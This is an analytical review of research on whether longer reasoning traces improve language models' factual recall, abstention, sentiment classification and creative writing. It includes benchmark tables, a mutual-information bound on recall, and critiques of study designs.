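The study tested 14 reasoning models on closed-book questions from three sets: 800 from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, and 824 from FRAMES. The FACTS Parametric questions reflect what people commonly want to know. FRAMES questions often require several facts, such as one that asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

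To lengthen the thinking, the researchers raised the effort setting on six models, including GPT-5, and the token budget for thinking on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For five open models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking, up to 12 times.

Most models were instructed to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80 percent of the questions with this instruction, so their prompt omitted it.

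For most models, accuracy hardly changed. o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens at high effort as at low effort and scored about the same on all three sets. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES from low to medium effort but nothing more at high effort, although their traces more than doubled in length. But the test could have missed small gains. If a tenth of the 800 SimpleQA answers were right only at high effort and another tenth only at low effort, the standard error of the gain would be about 1.6 points.

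The main exceptions were the two Gemini 2.5 models, which gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA and even more on FRAMES as the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The smallest budget often cut their thinking short, so these gains reflect the harm of interrupting a short trace more than the benefit of a long one. For example, one question was who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro got as far as the new birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly named Harold Wilson.

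With longer thinking, the share of wrong answers changed much more than the share of right ones. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose by at least 5 points on every question set.

Two models, by contrast, gave fewer wrong answers when they thought longer. Grok-3 mini's error rate fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA, 8.0 on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES. The 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation's error rate fell by more than 12 points on SimpleQA as its average trace grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens, although it still made more errors than Qwen3-8B or the distilled Llama model.

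### Answers to questions the model had declined

Zhao and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered wrongly at one level of thinking but not at the other. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95 percent of the new errors at high effort were on questions the model had declined at low effort, and only 5 percent were on questions it had answered correctly. Longer thinking therefore did little damage to correct answers and mostly led the model to answer questions it had previously declined.

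The models that made fewer errors had also changed how often they answered. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini no longer got wrong at high effort, it declined 93.1 percent and answered the rest correctly. The 14B distillation declined 88.8 percent of the questions it no longer got wrong. By contrast, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's budget on FRAMES rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5 percent of the errors that disappeared became right answers, probably because the model could now finish its reasoning.

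An invented example with 100 questions shows how accuracy and errors can rise together.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 43 |
| Wrong | 15 | 27 |
| Declined | 45 | 30 |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 73% | 61% |
| Right minus wrong | 25 | 16 |

At high effort the model answers 15 more questions and gets 3 of them right. Accuracy rises by 3 points, but the share of its answers that are wrong rises from 27 to 39 percent. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the extra answers help overall only when more than half of them are right.

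Zhao and colleagues also report an F-score, a measure that is more forgiving of wrong answers. For 100 questions, it is

F = 2 × right / (100 + answers given)

In the example, the F-score is 80 / 155, or 52 percent, at low effort and 86 / 170, or 51 percent, at high effort. To keep an F-score of 52 percent steady, about a quarter of any extra answers must be right. GPT-5's F-score on SimpleQA stayed at around 52 percent while its thinking grew tenfold, so roughly a quarter of its extra answers were probably right, compared with 74 percent of its answers at low effort. The extra answers are therefore better than random guesses at names and dates, but much less reliable than the ones GPT-5 gives after a short trace.

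Extra thinking didn't help much even for users who might accept the additional errors to get the model's best guess. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the instruction to decline, GPT-5 and o3-mini had nearly the same accuracy at every effort level. Wrong answers exceeded 70 percent of the total for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 90 percent for Qwen3-8B.

### Traces that argue for a guess

The reasoning traces suggest one reason why a model answers a question at high effort that it declined at low effort. Zhao and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b often proposed a tentative answer, then invented evidence for it until the answer looked certain. They compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe.

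One question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the AAAI, an association for AI research. At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014 in its trace and declined to answer. At high effort, it considered several other years and kept returning to 2005, at first only as a possibility. Later it cited a memory of reading about the 2005 award, then a line on his CV, then an entry on the association's website, though it could not look up any of these. It answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993. The trace also included the claim that the AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001, which would have ruled out the correct answer.

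In another trace, the model generated the correct release dates but rejected them. The question was about the main villain of a game released ten years before *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* by the same developer. The trace first dated *Wonderlands* to 2024, which led to a game from 2014 and a villain that doesn't match the reference answer. Late in the trace, the model gave the correct dates, 2022 for *Wonderlands* and 2012 for *Borderlands 2*, but then rejected them and returned to its earlier answer.

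Zhao and colleagues also measured where the wrong final answer first appeared in the trace.

| Questions | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 45.7% of the way through | 17.2% |
| FRAMES | 68.2% | 26.3% |

After the wrong answer first appeared, it kept recurring, more often at high effort and often with invented details. At high effort it appears earlier as a percentage of the trace but can appear later in tokens, because the trace is much longer. If a low-effort trace has 100 tokens and a high-effort one has 800, the wrong answer first appears at about token 46 in the short trace and token 138 in the long one. The larger difference is in how much the model writes afterwards, which grows from 54 tokens to 662.

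This fits the idea that invented support in a trace leads the model to answer, but it doesn't establish it, because any long trace has more room for repetition. Many of the high-effort errors are also on questions the model declined at low effort, so the two sets of traces cover partly different questions. A direct test would insert invented support into a short trace, or delete it from a long one, and check whether this changed the model's decision to answer. Grok-3 mini is a counterexample, because it declined more questions after thinking for longer.

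### What a model cannot find by thinking

Zhao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the flat accuracy. It concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from general patterns, such as a stranger's birthday. The argument has four steps:

1. Before training, the birthday could be any of 365 dates, all equally likely.
2. Training may leave information about the birthday in the model's weights. If the training text contained no information about it, the weights contain none.
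3. Everything the model writes depends only on the question, the weights and the random choices in sampling. Of these, only the weights can hold information about the birthday.
4. The final answer depends on what the model has written, so it can't hold more information about the birthday than the weights do.

In symbols, let A be the true answer, M the trained model, T everything it writes and R its final answer. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a given question,

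I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

T can be one long trace or many separate attempts, so the limit applies to both. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns it into a limit on accuracy. With m equally likely answers and information measured in bits,

accuracy ≤ (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

For 365 dates, log₂ m is about 8.5, so if the weights contain no information about the birthday, accuracy can't exceed 1 / 8.5, or 12 percent. This is a loose limit, since a random guess is right only 0.3 percent of the time. Even so, a model that answered every question of this kind would get at least 88 percent wrong, however long it thought, and could avoid these errors only by declining to answer.

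The bound depends on what the weights contain, not on what the model can say immediately. Suppose a model gives the wrong date when asked directly for a person's birthday but always completes the person's biography with the right one. Its weights then hold all 8.5 bits, and the inequality allows perfect accuracy. Recalling the biography in a trace would let the model use this information without adding to it, so the bound is compatible with the recall view. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction, calling questions compute-limited when the model has the information but fails to use it, and information-limited when it doesn't have enough.

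This also means that the bound alone can't explain why accuracy stops rising. Even with thinking, the leading models that Calderon and colleagues tested failed to recall some facts that their weights contained. SimpleQA was designed to be difficult, so more of its facts may be missing from the weights, but accuracy scores don't show how many. Researchers could test whether a model has encoded each SimpleQA fact, then raise its reasoning effort. If the bound is the main obstacle, longer thinking should help with the encoded facts and add only errors on the others.

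Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with and without a search tool on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which have obscure answers that depend on several clues. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 percent and cut wrong answers from 16.6 to 8.0 percent. Without search, accuracy did not change even with nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 points. The theory predicts this result, but the two conditions differ in more than access to new information, because a model with search can also spend its extra tokens on searching.

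### Turning thinking on and making it longer

The recall studies, in which thinking helped models produce facts they otherwise missed, compared thinking on with thinking off. Zhao and colleagues mostly compared short traces with longer ones, which may explain why accuracy stayed flat in their study. An appendix to their study also compares thinking on with thinking off. The table gives the results on SimpleQA, with thinking at its lowest setting for the commercial models and at its natural length for Qwen3. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

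| Model | Right, off | Right, on | Wrong, off | Wrong, on | Share of answers right, off | Share of answers right, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% | 45% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% | 15% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% | 30% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% | 5% | 10% |
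| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 48.6% | 33.1% | 8% | 9% |

GPT-5 doubled its accuracy with an average of 477 thinking tokens. Its share of wrong answers fell by 9.6 points, which would not have happened if it had only answered more questions. GPT-5 mini also gave more right answers and far fewer wrong ones.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gain of 9.8 points is harder to interpret. Turning thinking on cut the share of questions the model declined from 58 to 30 percent, while its answers stayed about as reliable. Some of the gain must therefore come from answering more often. But a model usually declines the questions on which its confidence is lowest, so answering many more of them with about the same reliability suggests that recall improved too. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar gain for the same model.

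The two Qwen3 models gained nothing in accuracy. Thinking mainly made them decline to answer more often, which cut Qwen3-8B's wrong answers by 47 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these small models may not have stored enough facts. On FRAMES, however, where the model has to combine facts, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score by 8.7 points and Qwen3-14B's by 9.7.

Most of the benefit for recall seems to come from the first few hundred tokens, and Gekhman and colleagues found that making filler longer eventually stopped helping. These findings apply only to the traces that models write now, and Ma and Hewitt argue that models could learn to write traces that are better for recall.

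The studies also measure success differently. Gekhman and colleagues mostly reported pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of up to 100 sampled answers is right. Zhao and colleagues scored a single answer, and in an additional test they took the most common of up to 15 sampled answers per question. Suppose 10 of 100 sampled answers are right, 30 give the same wrong name and the rest are scattered. The question counts as solved under pass@100, but a majority vote gives the wrong name. Thinking can therefore help a model recall a stored fact in some samples without making it the model's usual answer.

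Voting barely changed accuracy for most models. The largest gain on SimpleQA was 4 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it took 15 times the computation. Unlike longer thinking, voting reduced wrong answers for every model tested. They fell by about 5 points for o3-mini, 8 for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for the 14B distillation, and most of them became abstentions. This is probably because wrong guesses tend to differ from one attempt to the next, while "I don't know" is the same each time and can win the vote. When avoiding wrong answers is important, several short attempts may therefore be a better use of tokens than one long trace.

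### Accuracy and abstention in 2026 models

All the models in the study are now at least a generation old. The most useful recent figures come from a test by the company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues designed it because most tests reward models for guessing rather than abstaining (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models answer questions from memory in fields such as law, health, business and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero.

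The test also has a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. This differs from the error share that Zhao and colleagues use. In the invented example above, wrong answers rise from 15 to 27 percent of all questions, while the hallucination rate rises from 25 to 47 percent. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. In September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* rankings was 1 percent, for a model with about a billion parameters, presumably because it declined almost everything it didn't know.

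The published rankings include some models at several effort levels. The Claude Fable 5.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as of December 2026. The Claude Opus 5 figures come from the August rankings in *AA-Omniscience*, which used an earlier set of questions, so only comparisons between effort levels of the same model are meaningful. The last column is the difference between the other two.

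| Model and effort | Right | Net score | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 77% | 64 | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, xhigh | 78% | 65 | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | 67 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | 60% | 35 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 61% | 37 | 24% |

Each step up in effort added about one point of accuracy, and wrong answers did not increase. GPT-5.5 showed a similar rise in April, from 56 percent at high effort to 57 at xhigh, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. GPT-6 Astra's net score fell from 44 to 43 between the same two levels. Rounding and chance could explain any one of these small changes. The results fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that accuracy levels off, but not the sharp rise in errors that team saw in older OpenAI models. They do not cover low effort or thinking off, where most of the gain in recall appeared.

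Even at its highest setting, Claude Fable 5.2 answers wrongly, instead of declining to answer, on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. How often a model answers when it doesn't know also varies between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a then-record accuracy of 67.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, up from 65.4 for Claude Fable 5, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6 to 72.6 percent. These figures imply 1.8 points more right answers and 1.8 points more wrong ones, which leaves the net score unchanged.

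Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same pattern for Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards. On the public part of the test, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Accuracy alone would make the newer model appear to know more.

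OpenAI's models changed in the opposite direction. In Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the hallucination rate falls from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rises by 4 points. If accuracy rose from 50 to 54 percent, for example, wrong answers would fall from 46 to about 23 percent of all questions. Both models ran at their highest effort, so long thinking doesn't have to come with a high rate of guessing.

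## Does thinking help or harm sentiment classification?

Long reasoning traces raised accuracy by about 4 points on both sets of film reviews in the seventeen-dataset comparison, but other studies report that reasoning makes models worse at judging sentiment. Most people can tell at a glance whether a review is favorable, so if reasoning does harm accuracy on this task, that would support the view that deliberation damages quick judgements. However, much of the reported harm was measured by comparing different models or different prompts.

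### Three datasets with 2, 5 and 27 labels

The largest of these studies, *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026), compared 12 pairs of models, one reasoning and one non-reasoning, on three datasets: IMDB film reviews, labelled positive or negative; Amazon product reviews, with five grades from strongly negative to strongly positive; and GoEmotions, social media comments labelled with 27 emotions. It tested each model on each dataset with seven different numbers of labelled examples in the prompt, from 0 to 50, for a total of 504 configurations.

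They report F1 scores instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's "angry" labels that are right, with recall, the share of the angry comments that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 50 of 100 comments are angry, and a model labels 40 as angry, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 75 percent, its recall is 60 percent and its F1 is 67 percent. When there are several labels, researchers calculate F1 for each one and average the results. Huang and Wang give common labels more weight in that average, whereas a macro average counts every label equally.

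Huang and Wang conclude that reasoning harms simple classification, by up to 19.9 points on IMDB, and helps with classifying fine-grained emotions, by up to 16.0 points. But these figures come from different kinds of comparison. The loss is the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and its base model, DeepSeek-V3, so it includes the effects of everything else that changed in R1's training. The gain is the difference between running Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, with thinking on and off.

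Seven of the 12 pairs are on/off comparisons like Magistral's. The next table gives their average F1 scores, first without examples and then with the number of examples that worked best for each model and mode.

| Dataset | Off, no examples | On, no examples | Change | Off, best number | On, best number | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 2 labels | 96.7 | 97.1 | +0.5 | 97.9 | 97.5 | −0.3 |
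| Amazon, 5 labels | 73.3 | 73.8 | +0.5 | 82.8 | 80.2 | −2.6 |
| GoEmotions, 27 labels | 32.5 | 36.7 | +4.3 | 38.3 | 41.7 | +3.4 |

Without examples, turning thinking on did no harm on average, even with only two labels. The changes on IMDB ranged from −0.9 to +2.1 points. The average change was half a point, or about two of the roughly 435 reviews in the test set.

The Amazon average combines much larger changes in both directions, from a loss of 10.2 points for the smallest model, IBM's Granite 3.3-2B, to a gain of 12.2 for Magistral. With examples in the prompt, there is some sign of harm from thinking on Amazon, but the two Granite models account for about four fifths of it.

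The gain on emotions is more consistent. Without examples, thinking improved six of the seven models, and the four Qwen3 models gained an average of 4.3 points. Magistral's 16-point gain is unusual because the model scored badly with thinking off. Adding examples, with thinking still off, raised its score from 22.0 to 35.0.

Huang and Wang argue that reasoning helps more as the number of labels grows. In the on/off comparison, the average gain without examples in the prompt was the same with five labels as with two. The gain was larger on GoEmotions, which has 27 labels, but its texts also come from a different source, so the number of labels may not be the only reason.

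### The 19.9-point loss

Without examples, R1 scored 78.0 on IMDB and V3 scored 97.9. With the best number of examples, both scored 99.3. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (Huang and Wang, 2025), an earlier paper that used the same datasets, reports that R1 needed only five examples to reach that score.

Overthinking probably doesn't explain so large a loss. R1's distilled versions, which also write traces, scored between 92.2 and 97.1 on the same reviews without examples. R1 may instead have had trouble with the format. The prompt asked for a rating on a "2-point scale" and an explanation, both returned in JSON (a text format that programs can read). Five examples would show R1 exactly what to return, but they probably couldn't teach it to recognize a favorable review. Huang and Wang don't report how many answers their scoring program could not read.

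Some other runs must have failed in a similar way. Across all the settings, the non-reasoning models averaged 91.5 on IMDB with a standard deviation of 20.8. If every score were between 50 and 100, the standard deviation could be at most 18.8, so at least one run scored below 50, roughly the score expected from guessing. At least one reasoning run must also have scored below 50, since the reasoning models averaged 86.7 with a standard deviation of 25.7. Because models score 95 or more in other settings, the failed runs probably returned unreadable answers or gave almost every review the same label. The overall IMDB loss of 4.8 points, which Huang and Wang cite as evidence against reasoning, therefore includes failures that may be unrelated to judging sentiment.

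The other four comparisons with base models show smaller but consistent losses on IMDB, from 0.9 to 5.3 points without examples. The distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters lost the most. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same model gained 7.4 points on SST2, the two-label set of film reviews, when it wrote a long trace instead of a short one. The two results are compatible if distillation made the model worse at this kind of task and its trace made up some of the loss. Huan and colleagues found that training a model to imitate traces can badly damage its ability to follow instructions, which would also hurt it on sentiment classification.

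### Minor faults in favorable reviews

Huang and Wang also propose an explanation for the harm. They read some of the outputs and found that thinking models often mentioned a small negative point, such as a weak subplot, before classifying a clearly positive review, and that this occasionally changed the answer to negative. The same tendency would help on GoEmotions, where telling disappointment from sadness requires attention to small cues.

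This explanation is plausible, but they don't say how many traces they read, how often a minor fault appeared or how many answers it changed. There is also little harm to explain, since the comparison with thinking on and off shows no average loss on IMDB without examples in the prompt.

Their earlier paper has some evidence against the idea that writing a trace generally makes a model give too much weight to small complaints. Among 339 strongly positive Amazon reviews, R1 downgraded 18 to "positive", while GPT-4o, which wrote no trace, downgraded 39. However, these are different models, so the comparison can't show whether the trace caused the difference.

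In one published trace, R1 gave a complaint a lot of weight. The reviewer praised a memory card's storage size but wrote "Got duped" about a sale price that turned out to be the normal price. R1 decided that the feeling of being tricked outweighed the praise and answered "negative". GPT-4o answered "positive". The label was "strongly positive", so both were wrong, though few readers would call this a clearly positive review. In another case, R1's reasoning led it to give the negative points too little weight. The review, labeled "strongly negative", described problems that other people had reported with a memory card, but R1 answered "neutral" because the reviewer had not described any personal experience.

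A better test would remove the sentence about a minor fault from each trace, have the model answer again, and count how often the verdict changed.

### Financial news and the neutral label

The best-known claim of overthinking in sentiment classification comes from *Reasoning or Overthinking* (Vamvourellis and Mehta, 2025), which tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini on Financial PhraseBank, a set of 4,845 sentences from financial news. Between five and eight people with knowledge of finance had labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative for investors. Vamvourellis and Mehta tried four prompts, which asked for a direct answer, short reasoning, long reasoning, or an answer followed by an explanation.

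GPT-4o did best when it answered directly. The figures below come from the published confusion matrices, which count each combination of true and predicted label.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Neutral sentences called positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 77.4% | 77.6 | 20% |
| GPT-4o, short reasoning | 74.1% | 73.8 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 76.5% | 77.2 | 24% |
| GPT-4.1, short reasoning | 67.2% | 67.8 | 36% |
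| o3-mini, direct | 67.4% | 70.0 | 43% |
| o3-mini, short reasoning | 65.6% | 68.2 | 44% |

The o3-mini rows are weak evidence about the effect of a trace, because o3-mini is a reasoning model and thinks before answering regardless of the prompt. On one sentence, it used 721 tokens with the direct prompt, while GPT-4o used 10. It is also smaller than GPT-4o, so the gap between them could have other causes.

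GPT-4.1 offers a fairer comparison. Its accuracy fell 9 points with reasoning, entirely because it became less likely to label neutral sentences as neutral. It got slightly more of the positive and negative sentences right, and it rarely confused positive with negative under either prompt.

The prompts may be partly responsible. They asked whether a headline was good or bad for the company's share price, and the model could answer YES, NO, or UNKNOWN if it was uncertain. The researchers counted UNKNOWN as neutral. But none of the three answers fits well when a sentence clearly contains no news. One neutral sentence only describes a property company and the cities where it owns offices. o3-mini called it positive with all four prompts, and its explanations treated the description as news of expansion.

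The prompt that asked for the answer first is a useful control because an explanation can't affect an answer the model has already given. On sentences where all the annotators agreed, GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 89.0 with the direct prompt, 83.0 with the answer-first prompt and 77.6 with short reasoning. So GPT-4.1 lost 6 of the 11 points before writing any explanation, and GPT-4o lost 3.0 of 5.4. Differences in the prompts' wording or format must account for that part of the loss, and reasoning can account only for the rest.

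Vamvourellis and Mehta also found that longer outputs were usually less accurate. With the long-reasoning prompt, GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 82.0 on the 20% of sentences with the shortest outputs and 49.0 on the 20% with the longest. Harder sentences may explain both the longer outputs and the errors.

A second study, *FinSentLLM* (2025), reports that GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini on financial sentiment, but this too compares two different models.

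### Sound reasoning and the wrong label

Reasoning sometimes improves a model's analysis but lowers its score. In one PhraseBank sentence, an airline's passenger traffic rose by 3.2 percent and its capacity by 12.2 percent. All the annotators labeled this positive, and so did GPT-4o when it answered directly. With short reasoning, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both wrote that capacity had grown much faster than demand, and answered "negative". The arithmetic supports their answer, since the share of seats filled fell by about 8 percent (1.032 / 1.122 ≈ 0.92).

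The labels record how annotators reacted to the sentences, not what happened to share prices. A model that analyzes the news more carefully than the annotators did will therefore lose points, even when it would give an investor better advice. Whether this is harmful depends on what the classification is for.

Random mistakes in the labels would have a different effect. Suppose a share e of the labels in a two-label set are wrong, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the model's answers. If the model's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy is

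a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × a

The measured gain from thinking is therefore the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 5 percent of labels wrong, a true gain of 4 points would appear as 3.6 on average. Random mistakes can hide a gain, but they can't turn it into a consistent loss. That happens only if the labels are wrong in the particular cases where a trace changes the answer, as in the airline example.

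The PhraseBank results are also evidence against random mistakes as the cause of the loss. Random mistakes should cause the largest loss on sentences where the annotators disagreed, but GPT-4.1 with short reasoning lost 4.8 points where only 50 to 65 percent of annotators agreed and 11.4 points where all of them agreed.

Labelling mistakes matter more when models are close to a perfect score. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had dictionary experts review a test in which models choose the right meaning of a word in a sentence. The experts changed 211 labels and removed 56 questions that had no good answer. On the corrected test, the best models scored about 95 percent, and the top three model families were statistically tied. IMDB scores are even higher, so a few wrong labels among 435 reviews could decide whether thinking appears to help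 or hurt.

### "No movement, no yuks"

In their published sentiment example, Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to rate the line "no movement, no yuks, not much of anything" from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). The label is 1. In the short trace, the model immediately answered 1, then explained that the line was not extremely negative. In the long trace, it suggested that "yuks" might be a typo for jokes or laughs, noted that every phrase was negative, hesitated between 0 and 1, and chose 0.

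Both answers are negative and differ only in degree, although the example looks like overthinking. Both would be right on the two-label version of the test, and the line gives little reason to prefer 1 to 0. Philippov and colleagues found a similar problem with very fine distinctions between word meanings. Even the experts often disagreed on the hardest words, and merging similar meanings raised both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy.

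All five models, including Qwen3-8B, did better with thinking on both SST2 and SST5, the five-label set of film reviews. If traces mainly made models less reliable at choosing between neighboring grades, thinking should have hurt on SST5 and made little difference on SST2. The example is therefore unrepresentative, even of the model that produced it.

Confusion between neighboring grades probably affects the Amazon results. R1 and GPT-4o differ mainly in how readily they use "strongly". R1 labeled 8 of 29 negative reviews "strongly negative", while GPT-4o labeled none that way. GPT-4o also gave more of the strongly positive reviews a lower grade than R1 did. Since strongly positive reviews make up about three fifths of the test set, a model that uses "strongly" more freely has an advantage whether or not it understands the reviews better.

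### Examples in the prompt

Examples can show a model where the boundaries between such grades lie. With thinking off, adding examples raised the average Amazon score from 73.3 to 82.8, a far larger gain than thinking gave. Thinking raised Magistral's Amazon score by 12.2 points without examples, but lowered it by 0.9 points when both modes had them. For product reviews, thinking may partly make up for not knowing how the annotators used the labels, and examples do this better and more efficiently.

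On GoEmotions, examples alone raised the average score by 5.9 points, thinking alone by 4.3, and both together by 9.2, so the two gains nearly add up. The figures with examples are slightly inflated because Huang and Wang used the test data to pick the best of seven settings. Scores can also vary a lot between settings. R1's F1 on Amazon was 84.7 with 20 examples, 91.4 with 30, and 86.9 with 40.

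Examples don't explain why the film-review gains differ from the losses on financial news, because neither experiment used any.

### How direct the short answers are

Comparing results with thinking on and off is probably cleaner for sentiment than for mathematics, where models often move their working into the answer when thinking is off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models wrote out reasoning with thinking turned off. Models did this least on yes-or-no questions, more on multiple-choice questions and most on open-ended ones. Choosing a sentiment label is closest to the first two. Huang and Wang also ask for the label before the explanation, so with thinking off the model has to give its label before writing any explanation.

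In the seventeen-dataset comparison, by contrast, some of the answers meant to be short were long on both SST2 and SST5. On SST5, the distilled 14B model averaged 334 tokens with the short trace and 439 with the long one, and gained only 1.1 points from the longer trace. The 32B model averaged 154 and 611 tokens and gained 6.2 points.

Qwen3-8B is the only model in both this comparison and Huang and Wang's on/off tests, and its results in the two hardly conflict. Without examples, thinking raised its score by 4.7 points on SST2, 1.9 on SST5, 6.8 on Amazon and 2.6 on GoEmotions, and lowered it by 0.5 on IMDB. The model had less room to improve on IMDB, where it scored 98.2 with thinking off, than on SST2, where it scored 88.5. The length of the texts may also matter. IMDB entries are full reviews in which the writer usually gives a verdict several times, whereas an SST entry is often a single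 sentence or phrase.

Newer models can do very well on some sentiment tasks without writing anything. In *Decision Models for Financial NLP*, Liu, Huang and Yang (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna through an OpenAI interface that returns a probability for each label and no text. Without any examples, the model labelled 96 percent of 1,000 PhraseBank sentences correctly, so a trace could add at most 4 points. The prompt defined each label, which may have avoided the confusion over neutral sentences, and the sample may have been easier than the full set. The same model scored only 65 percent on sentiment in financial headlines, which leaves more room for thinking to help, but the study did not test the model with a trace.

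### Newer evidence on emotions

The gain on fine-grained emotions also appears in a newer model family. *PerSo* (2026), a test of social understanding in conversations where one person tries to persuade another, compares Qwen-3.5 models with thinking on and off. Thinking raised accuracy on emotions from 35.75 to 41.25 percent for the 35-billion-parameter model and from 41.0 to 48.75 percent for the 397-billion-parameter one. But it lowered the smaller model's accuracy on people's intentions from 73.75 to 66.5 percent. *PerSo* suggests that emotions depend on subtle cues, while other information is usually stated more openly and needs less interpretation.

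Prompted reasoning seems to be less useful. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) reports that chain-of-thought prompts did not help models predict the emotion words people used to describe their own feelings. With these prompts, the small model Gemma-2-9B sometimes failed to answer with an emotion word. Reasoning training may explain why Qwen3 and Qwen-3.5 benefit when older models did not, but the tasks also differ.

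Models that write no text can also classify emotions reasonably well. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that only returns probabilities for the labels. Jev had a macro F1 of 48.4 on an emotion test, better than 12 of the 19 language models, while the best of them, Claude Opus 5, scored 61.9. The choice of model made a larger difference on that test than the 4 points that thinking added on average to GoEmotions scores.

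## How much creative tasks gain from thinking, and why

Researchers call at least three abilities "creative": recognizing creative work, for example by choosing the film that best suits a viewer; writing a good story, speech or advertisement; and coming up with many different ideas for the same request. In the seventeen-dataset comparison, long traces added an average of only 1.1 points on the two datasets that test recognition.

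In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on eight tasks and scored the responses for quality (how well they do their job), novelty (how far they depart from the usual answers) and diversity (how much they differ from one another). Ten ordinary but unrelated uses for a bottle, for example, are diverse but not novel. Models that scored high on one measure rarely did so on the others, and novelty often correlated weakly or negatively with the rest. Thinking could therefore improve the quality of a model's writing without making its ideas more varied.

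### Writing scores and mathematics scores

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R²-Write*, compared three pairs of models with and without thinking on two writing tests and two mathematics tests.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 71.2 | 71.8 | 78.2 | 79.1 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
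| HelloBench | 71.9 | 72.2 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 78.0 |
| MATH-500 | 86.8 | 96.4 | 88.2 | 97.5 | 92.2 | 98.8 |
| AIME25 | 20.9 | 67.3 | 24.6 | 73.9 | 43.9 | 87.5 |

Only the Qwen3-8B pair shares weights. The other two pairs are separate models.

Thinking raised the writing scores by 0.3 to 1.2 percent and the AIME25 scores by 99 to 222 percent. These relative figures exaggerate the contrast, because the models scored so low on AIME25 without thinking. On MATH-500, which is a fairer comparison, thinking removed 73 percent of Qwen3-8B's errors, while on WritingBench it closed only 2 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

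However, a writing score is another language model's rating rather than a percentage of correct answers, and perhaps no text would earn 100. Differences between models are a better guide to how large a gain is. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B scores 67.4 on WritingBench, Qwen3-8B 71.8 and GPT-5 85.9. Doubling the model's size added 4.4 points, while thinking added 0.6.

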